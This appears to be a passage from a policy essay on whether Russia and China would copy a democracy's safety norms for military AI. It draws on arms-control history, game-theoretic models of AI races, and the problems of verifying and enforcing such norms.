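Simplicity seems to help more in getting states to accept a norm than in getting them to keep it. Scharre and Lamberth find that complete bans do better than rules with exceptions, and in 2022 they counted the bans on germ weapons and landmines as largely successful. That judgment is fair if success is measured by what most countries do. But the simple ban on germ weapons did not restrain the Soviet Union, and five countries have since left the landmine treaty.

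The evidence about rules with exceptions is more worrying for military AI, because most safety norms for AI are rules of this kind. Early in the twentieth century, governments agreed that submarines and bombers could attack some targets but not others. They held back at first, then found the limits impractical in war and attacked the forbidden targets too.

The pressure column can mislead because governments seldom threaten a state into doing what it already wants to do. Three of the clearest successes therefore involved no pressure. Commercial hacking is the only case in which a state came under heavy pressure to give up something it valued highly, and China's conduct did improve for a while. Sustained pressure can probably get a state to accept such a norm, but that conclusion rests on one case, in which Xi was also reorganising his army.

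The satellite pledge doesn't fit this pattern well. It required little sacrifice and was simple and easy to check, but both rivals voted against it. It's also unclear whether to call it a failure. *Theories of Norm Strength and Erosion in International Relations* (2025) describes how scholars who measure norms in different ways, such as by compliance or legal character, have reached competing conclusions. Compliance with the satellite norm has been perfect since 2022, but neither rival accepts it. Russia's silence on nuclear launch is a similar puzzle. The hacking norm is an exception in the other direction, because it was demanding and vague, yet China partly followed it for a time.

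### Would the rival have done it anyway?

If the best predictor of whether a rival adopts a norm is how little it has to give up, then in many of the apparent successes the rival may have been following its own interests and needed no example. Showing that American conduct or diplomacy mattered requires evidence that we wouldn't expect to find if it hadn't.

| Apparent success | What would show that the example, or the bargain, mattered |
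|---|---|
| Nuclear locks, Soviet Union | Design papers that cite the American device, or show that Soviet engineers had earlier dismissed the idea |
| Civilian nuclear security, China | Sites whose staff had no American training stayed lax for longer |
| Short-range nuclear weapons | A Soviet plan for smaller cuts, dated shortly before Bush's call |
| Conduct at sea, Soviet Union | Soviet captains went on harassing navies that had no such agreement |
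| Commercial hacking, China | Thefts fell faster in the United States than in countries that had threatened nothing |
| Satellite tests | A planned test that leaders cancelled because of the pledge |
| Landmines, United States | Records of officials refusing commanders' requests for mines because of the treaty |
| Nuclear launch, China | A plan for automated launch that leaders dropped after American requests, or new orders after Lima |

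Most of this evidence, if it exists, is in closed archives. The hacking case may be testable, because 80 of the 262 break-ins that FireEye counted were outside the United States. If those fell as steeply as the American ones, Xi's reorganisation becomes the better explanation for the decline. The clearest trace of influence in any of these cases is in American policy, since the Pentagon took wording for its 2014 landmine policy from a treaty the United States had refused to join.

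Another test is whether a rival keeps following a norm after the democracy stops. If Chinese officers still make the final decision themselves after the Pentagon loosens its rules, their caution did not depend on the American example. If they leave that decision to AI, the example may have mattered, but fear of falling behind a faster American force would have the same effect. Trump's order to update the Pentagon's directive sets up this test, although both armies may keep the relevant orders secret.

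### Famous cases are not a sample

The fourteen rows are weaker evidence than they seem. The same three governments appear repeatedly, and a case usually becomes famous because something dramatic happened or somebody opened an archive. An army that quietly copied a neighbour's test procedures would not be on the list. Some of the successes may also not be real. Many people would have counted the germ weapons treaty as a success before the defection of 1989.

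Grigorescu and Replogle complain that earlier research focused on people promoting new, weak norms, mostly assumed that those norms were good, and neglected attempts to change norms that were already strong. A reader of that research would expect norms to spread more often than they do.

Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026), in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, use a database of 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021 rather than the famous cases. Nearly 40 per cent of the agreements have no oversight, not even a duty to consult. States made 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s. One of those two, New START, expired in February 2026. Wan and colleagues think verification requires both sides to trust each other at a time when both feel highly vulnerable.

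If they are right, the pattern in the table may partly reflect when the cases occurred. Moscow's three clear successes in practice all began between the early 1960s and 1991, and a similar offer might fare worse today. The database contains only agreements that governments reached, so it can't show how often a state set an example and nobody responded.

The wider record on the laws of war is mixed too. According to *The Laws of War as an International Institution* (Morrow, 2009), states have generally followed the treaties on chemical weapons, but limits on targeting civilians have generally failed.

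### How norms end

A rival that copies a norm may not keep it. *Norm challenges and norm death* (Panke and Petersohn, 2016) uses six cases to explain why some norms disappear and others only shrink. Both happen only when a norm's challengers are stronger than its defenders. The norm then disappears if it is precise and circumstances are changing, because nobody can reinterpret it to fit. If it is vague and circumstances are stable, governments keep it but apply it more narrowly.

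The mine treaty only partly fits this pattern. Its terms are precise, so when the danger of war grew, Russia's neighbours could not reinterpret them and had to leave. But the ban remains in place despite their departure.

Percy and Sandholtz (2022), in *Why norms rarely die*, think scholars who declare a norm dead are usually wrong. They re-examine four norms that others had declared dead or dying, including those against torture and unrestricted submarine warfare, and conclude that states had modified or replaced them. They consider compliance a poor measure of a norm's strength because a norm can survive a great deal of disobedience. That may be right, but a soldier facing a badly tested drone is safer only if the other army complies.

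"Human control" is vague enough to last as a norm. The more likely danger is that governments will keep promising it while it covers less and less. For example, the 2022 commitment on nuclear launch included the word "informing", but the later Lima version left it out.

### Which parts of military AI safety a rival might copy

Military AI safety involves several norms, and they do not all resemble the same historical case. The forecasts below cover Russia and China over the next few years.

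| Norm | Cost to the rival | Could others see a breach? | Simple norm? | Useful pressure | Words | Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human decision on nuclear launch | Low | No | Yes | Requests at summits | China has, Russia might | Very likely |
| Testing and reliability | Low in peacetime, higher in war | Rarely | The principle, not the method | Little | Partial | Likely, but uneven |
| Limits on where, how long and what a weapon attacks | Moderate | Partly | Partly | Reciprocity | Likely in general terms | Possible |
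| Human approval of each target | High where jamming is heavy | Rarely | Yes | Little | Unlikely | Unlikely in a major war |

The forecast is most favourable for nuclear launch, where another country's example matters least. Few countries are involved, which Scharre and Lamberth consider an advantage for any agreement. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) acknowledges that limits on AI are hard to verify and recommends that governments impose limits on themselves. Self-imposed limits could work for the launch decision because a state has its own reasons to be careful.

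Testing resembles the nuclear locks, because an army has its own reasons to want it. Russia and China will probably test for failures that kill their own soldiers or waste expensive drones, and less for mistakes that kill only foreign civilians. In a long war, an officer may also prefer unreliable drones this month to the same number of good ones next year. An American example or training could still improve how Russia and China test, if the United States were willing to help a rival's weapons work.

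Human approval of each target is the norm least likely to be copied, because jamming can cut the link between a weapon and its operator. Sweijs and Romansky point out that a weapon can switch between modes with and without AI, or receive new software after an inspection, so a rival could drop human approval with little risk of anyone proving it. Rivals also have no clear American example to copy, since the Pentagon's directive does not require such approval.

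A democracy's example might have the most effect on limits to autonomy. Drones that must stay inside a set area or stop after an hour can't reach some targets, but they also don't wander off and start a fight. Each side may accept such limits if the other does, which would make this an assurance game. Each can see the other's drone cross a line, but not a timer in its software. Scharre and Lamberth warn against basing rules for a new technology on technical details that will soon change, so a minimum distance would probably last longer than a definition of autonomy. A distance rule would have a better chance away from China's coast, where Beijing objects less to American patrols.

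## Reasons to doubt that authoritarian rivals would copy, and the replies

Sceptics give five main reasons why Russia and China would not copy a democracy's safety norms for military AI. Only one, that nobody inside either country could enforce the norm, depends on the two countries being authoritarian. The other four would apply to any rival: safety takes time, software is hard to inspect, a norm may favour whoever is ahead, and the democracy may abandon the norm.

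### Does the side that is behind skip safety?

Testing keeps a weapon out of use for months, so sceptics argue that a country that thinks it is losing a race will skip the tests, however careful its rival is. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models this formally. In the model, each country cares about how capable its AI is compared with the other's, so a country that pauses to make its AI safer becomes less secure if the other carries on. If safety work slows progress, both countries cut it to the lowest level they can tolerate.

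In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired players in such a race and analysed the choices of 338 of them. Each round, players chose between safe development, which moved them one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Unsafe choices also raised the chance of a setback for a player who won or tied. The researchers expected players to be more cautious when the maximum risk was 90 per cent rather than 60 per cent, but the two groups behaved alike.

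In further analysis, players chose unsafe development more often when they had fallen behind, and more often after their opponent had chosen it. These comparisons were not planned in advance, so the findings are tentative, and players in a game may decide differently from generals. The effect of the opponent's choice also gives some support to those who expect rivals to copy safety norms, because an opponent's safe choice made players more likely to switch to safe development.

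Countries that are ahead can reason the same way. Pete Hegseth wrote in the AI strategy he sent to American commanders on 9 January 2026 that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (quoted in Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine*). Alignment here means an AI system does what its makers intend.

Depp's reply, that an unreliable weapon fails its owner, applies to both sides. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) go further in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, arguing that lowering safety standards to race China may cause the United States to lose, because enemies could exploit the AI's flaws and its mistakes would damage American operations. If so, an army that wants to win would test its weapons whether or not a norm required it.

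Kempkey and colleagues think the pressure to field unsafe AI in a war depends on how much performance an army gives up for safety and how much it values predictable weapons. It also depends on how long the war lasts. Suppose an army uses 1,000 drones a month and 60 per cent of them work. Three months of testing would raise that to 90 per cent, but the army would have no drones in the meantime. In a two-year war, testing gives it 18,900 working drones instead of 14,400. In a four-month war, it gets 900 instead of 2,400. Testing gives the army more working drones if the war lasts more than nine months, or if the army tests before the war starts. The reply is therefore strong in peacetime but weak when a country expects to fight next month.

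### A race in which all safety costs speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, show how far competition could push safety down. Their model has these parts:

1. Several teams race to build a powerful AI. Chance gives each team a capability between 0 and a maximum, µ.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (no risk).
3. A team's score is its capability minus its safety. The team with the highest score builds the AI.
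4. The AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety. Otherwise it causes a disaster.
5. A working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's working AI is worth 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams.

Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning is worth s × e more than losing, so the team gains εse/µ. But the cut also makes the team more likely to cause a disaster if it wins. With n equal teams, it wins one time in n, so it loses ε/n on average. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, at s = µ/(en), or at full safety if that formula gives more than 1.

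With two teams, µ = 1 and the highest enmity (e = 1), each team chooses a safety of 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. With five teams it is 80 per cent. Lower enmity helps a great deal, but better information usually does not, as the formulas show for two teams with µ = 1:

| What the teams know | Chance of disaster, e = 1 | Chance of disaster, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% |
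| Only their own | 67% | 56% |
| Everybody's | 67% | 42% |

A team that learns it is weak, or that its rival is close behind, has more reason to gamble. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) finds that information can also make a race less intense, because states that discover they are far apart compete less. In both models the information is about how capable a rival is, but a state verifying a safety norm wants to know how careful its rival is.

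Armstrong and colleagues do not consider a team that publicly commits to full safety, as believers in a good example recommend, but their assumptions imply a result. With two teams, µ = 1, e = 1 and nobody's capability known, the rival's best reply to a fully safe democracy is a safety of about 0.82. The rival is much more careful than in an open race, though it does not copy the democracy completely, because it needs to cut safety only a little to get ahead. The chance of disaster falls from 50 to about 12 per cent. The rival wins two times in three, but the democracy still benefits because it ends up with a working AI a third of the time instead of a quarter. But once the rival has settled on 0.82, the democracy could do better still by cutting its own safety, so it needs a commitment that it can't easily drop.

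Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, gets a similar result for AI companies. When one company slows to the pace all of them would choose together, its rivals slow only part of the way. Gan adds that the response depends on what the companies are competing for, and that rivals might not slow down at all.

Armstrong and colleagues assume a single race with one winner, in which any gain in safety means an equal loss of speed. Those assumptions may fit a race to build an AI that would decide the balance of power, but they fit drones much less well, because armies improve drones over years of fighting, no single type of drone wins the war, and a faulty drone may hurt mainly its owner.

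### How a safer weapon can make a rival bolder

In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe ask when states use a technology before they have learned to make it safe. Their model has three levels of knowledge. Two states start at different levels, and each has a chance of moving up a level in every round. A state can wait or field the most powerful version it knows how to build. At the second level, it can also choose a weaker version that it understands better. The powerful version improves a state's chance of winning but carries a higher risk of a disaster, which would hurt the other state too. At the third level, a state has mastered the technology and can use it without risk.

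Sharing a safety technique can backfire in this model. Suppose a rival can field a new weapon slowly or quickly, and would lose 100 points if an accident happened. The democracy shares a technique that halves the risk of an accident at either speed.

| Rival's choice | Military benefit | Risk before | Net gain before | Risk after | Net gain after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 10 | 4% | 6 | 2% | 8 |
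| Fast | 20 | 16% | 4 | 8% | 12 |

Before the democracy shares the technique, the rival goes slowly, because going slowly is worth 6 to it and going fast is worth only 4. Afterwards it goes fast, because going fast is now worth 12 and going slowly is worth 8. The technique halves the risk at each speed, but because the rival speeds up, the actual risk doubles from 4 to 8 per cent. To leave everyone safer, the technique would have had to cut the risk of going fast by more than three quarters, from 16 per cent to below 4 per cent.

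The full model can produce the same effect. In one case with fairly low enmity, Stafford and colleagues calculate that both states always field their most powerful version if its risk of disaster is below about 17 per cent. Above about 20 per cent, both can hold back, using only the weaker version if the laggard catches up. A technique that cuts the risk from 22 to 11 per cent therefore removes their reason for caution. With the model's other numbers for this case, the chance that the race ends in disaster rises from about 4 to about 12 per cent.

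A more hostile rival may already be going as fast as it can. If speed were worth 30 points in the table, the rival would go fast with or without the safety technique, and sharing it would halve the risk from 16 to 8 per cent. So the case for sharing safety methods is stronger with a bitter enemy than with a cautious competitor. American officials withheld nuclear weapon locks from Pakistan partly because they feared that safer weapons would make it bolder.

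The danger also depends on how far behind the laggard is. It is greatest when a hostile state is behind but still has a chance of winning. A state that is far behind gives up, and one that is level has room to be careful. In one of the model's cases, a hostile state that is behind runs an 11 per cent risk of disaster when it fields its best weapon. If it caught up, it could field an equally capable one at a risk of 1 per cent. Stafford and colleagues suggest that Russia's large investment in short-range nuclear weapons may be an example of a lagging state accepting more risk.

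The model assumes that each state can see how much the other knows and that both would rather lose than suffer a disaster. Its figures describe the safest outcome the two states could sustain, so real states might do worse. The main results hold even if a disaster harms only the state that causes it, which is closer to what happens when a drone malfunctions. States do accept that kind of harm, and an army can value reliable equipment but still decide that it cannot wait for it. Stafford and colleagues cite a figure of more than 15,000 people killed in accidents on American soil while the United States rushed new aircraft into service during the Second World War.

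### What can outsiders check?

Nuclear inspectors measure physical things. For example, a treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from the outside, so inspectors told them apart by the neutrons they gave off. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* points out that nobody has a comparable instrument for AI. Researchers who study the inner workings of models can't yet produce evidence that all experts would accept, so a state can easily make a promise about its software and then break it.

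Even complete access to a weapon might not show whether a country follows a rule requiring human approval. In the article on the Pentagon's definitions, Tan describes the Altius, an American drone that can reportedly carry out a whole attack by itself. The head of its manufacturer said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision. A crew could follow or break the rule with the same drone, depending on their orders that day.

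The reply is that outsiders can often see what weapons do, even if they can't see how they work. Sailors can measure how close a drone came to their ship. War also reveals a lot about a rival's technology. Tan reports that Ukrainian intelligence identified a Russian drone, the V2U, that can apparently find and attack targets after jamming has cut it off from its operator. Russia first used it in February 2025. Such evidence shows what a drone can do, but usually not whether a person chose a particular target.

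Some current proposals concern the most advanced AI models. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) explores ways to check that countries keep to limits on research, and acknowledges that cheats could use the work as a guide. Developers need many chips and a lot of electricity to build such models, so inspectors have something physical to look for. Such inspections would help little with an attack drone, whose software can run on a small chip.

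Secrecy is therefore a serious objection to a rule an army would like to break, such as human approval of each target, but a much weaker objection to tests that stop its own drones from crashing.

### Who would enforce the norm in Moscow or Beijing?

In a democracy, reporters can expose a dangerous weapon, courts can hear cases about it and legislators can refuse to pay for it. Nobody in Russia or China can reliably do any of this against the government's wishes. Khlaaf and Myers West recount that Chauncey Starr, an American engineer who pioneered the study of nuclear risk, thought autocracies and armed forces judge a danger mainly by its effect on the regime, while democracies also count the harm to each person. By that reasoning, an autocracy would fix a drone that loses battles but not one that occasionally kills villagers.

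No newspaper or court could make the Soviet government stop its germ weapons programme, even after the anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk. China also has fewer written rules for anyone to enforce. The United States, Britain and India have published principles for military AI, but China had not formalized any by November 2025, according to *Code, Command, and Conflict* (Mishra, Pandey and colleagues, 2025).

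The reply is that a ruler who fears losing control of the armed forces has his own reason to keep people in charge of weapons. Soviet leaders locked up their nuclear weapons without pressure from voters, and the Chinese military's newspaper tells officers that AI must not replace them. This motive may well last longer than a promise to foreigners, because the ruler's own survival depends on it.

But a ruler's self-interest in keeping control favors safeguards only against what could threaten him, such as a nuclear launch or an offensive that nobody ordered. It doesn't protect a foreign civilian whom a drone has mistaken for a soldier. And a ruler who distrusts his generals more than his software may give the software more authority.

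Enforcement in democracies is also weaker than the argument implies. Congress has not written the Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons into law, and officials have refused to discuss which weapons they have reviewed. Khlaaf and Myers West complain that the companies that build AI, rather than elected officials, are deciding how much risk is acceptable in the United States.

### Would the norm lock in an American lead?

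A country that already has a weapon can easily propose rules that make it harder for others to develop one. Russia complained that the American pledge on satellite tests did this, and China has warned major powers not to seek "absolute military advantage" through AI. Neither appears to have publicly rejected the American declaration on military AI for this reason, so it is unclear how much the worry affects them.

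The complaint that demanding test standards favor rich countries has some merit. Thorough testing takes engineers, test ranges and computing power, which rich countries can provide more easily. A Russian general who is short of chips may reasonably see such a standard as one more American advantage.

On the other hand, the American declaration does not ban any weapons, so a country could endorse it and still catch up with the United States. Limits can also hold back the leader, and China supported a ban on some autonomous weapons partly because its analysts thought the United States was ahead.

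The leading country could also offer something in return. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a pact in which the lagging country agrees not to pursue one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries with it. Both sides keep to the pact because they prefer it to a race, so it needs no outside enforcer. But when the rewards of being first are high, the pact works only if the gap between the two countries is neither too small nor too large. Washington is not currently offering China anything like this. Its September 2026 proposal to Beijing left out its controls on chip exports.

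### Will the democracy keep its own norm?

Recent events support this doubt more than any of the others. In 2025 Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's order on safe and trustworthy AI. Late that year the United States joined Russia in opposing two UN resolutions calling for closer scrutiny of military AI, according to The Conversation's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI* (2026). In a speech reported in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Hegseth counted "test and evaluation" among the barriers to speed and said, "we are blowing up these barriers". Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* argues that his January strategy measures success by how quickly the forces adopt a technology, not by whether it is reliable.

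A Chinese planner who reads these statements has little reason to believe that the United States will stay careful, and in an assurance game that doubt alone could end the restraint.

Defenders can reply that practice changes more slowly than policy. As of July 2026, Tan knew of no report that the United States had fielded an offensive weapon that chooses its own targets, though the Pentagon has never said that it has fielded none. Officers who must work beside a weapon will also want it tested, whatever their minister says. But this reply gives little support to the assumption that rivals will copy, because if American practice stays careful while American leaders promise speed, foreigners will hear the promises and see very little of the practice.

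### What safety is worth if nobody copies it

A democracy can have good reasons to keep a safety norm even if Russia and China ignore it. Tested weapons kill fewer of its own soldiers and fewer of the civilians it has a duty to spare, and allies are more willing to host such weapons.

Careful habits on one side also make an accidental war less likely, even if the other side does not copy them. Suppose each of two rivals has a 2 per cent chance every year of causing a dangerous crisis through an AI failure. The chance of at least one crisis in a year is then about 4 per cent. If one rival cuts its own risk to 0.5 per cent, the total falls to about 2.5 per cent.

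Safety knowledge can also spread from one country to others without an agreement. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that even unilateral research could make every country's practices safer. Stafford and colleagues' warning applies here too, since a small improvement in safety might encourage a cautious rival to take more risks.

The opposing claim is that a country will lose wars if it keeps to limits that its rivals don't copy. James Carlini, a consultant on communications networks, argues in International Policy Digest that if adversaries reject American ideas of responsible AI, keeping to them becomes "a liability, not a virtue". He thinks a country that limits itself while its enemy pushes ahead may be unable to deter an attack. He compares this to Vietnam, where American forces often fought under stricter rules than their opponents.

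History gives this claim limited support. The United States suffered no evident military harm from giving up germ weapons on its own, because it still had nuclear ones. Ukraine's case supports Carlini better, because Ukraine says that Russia's mines gave the invader an advantage. But Ukraine also used mines, so its experience can't show how much full compliance with the mine ban would have hurt its defense.

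Carlini nevertheless wants "rigorous testing" and the highest standards of software engineering. He objects to rules that stop an army from doing something useful, and much of AI safety does not restrict an army in this way.

| Safety measure | Benefit if nobody copies it | Cost if nobody copies it | Which argument fits better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing for reliability | Weapons that work and fewer deaths among a country's own troops | Delay, which is small in peacetime | Worth having alone |
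| Human decision on nuclear launch | Less chance of an accidental nuclear war | Very little, if enough missiles would survive an attack | Worth having alone |
| Checks that protect civilians | Fewer wrongful deaths and more support from allies | Some time and some missed targets | Worth having alone, unless the checks are very slow |
| Limits on where and how long a weapon operates | Fewer runaway attacks | Targets outside the limits escape | Depends on how tight the limits are |
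| Human approval of each target | Fewer mistakes, if the person has time to think | Drones that are useless when jamming cuts the link | Uncopied restraint may lose battles |
| Giving up autonomous weapons | No accidents with those weapons | Possibly large against an enemy that has them | Uncopied restraint may lose battles |

Human approval of each target is the most difficult case, because its benefit is also uncertain. The Conversation describes how people who supervise an AI system for a long time may stop paying attention and approve whatever it recommends. Their approval then adds delay without much safety. An army could require approval wherever the link to the drone works and civilians are nearby, and let the drone finish an attack alone over a stretch of front that the army has good reason to believe contains only soldiers. This rule would give a less careful enemy little advantage,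 but it would require commanders to be honest about where the civilians are.
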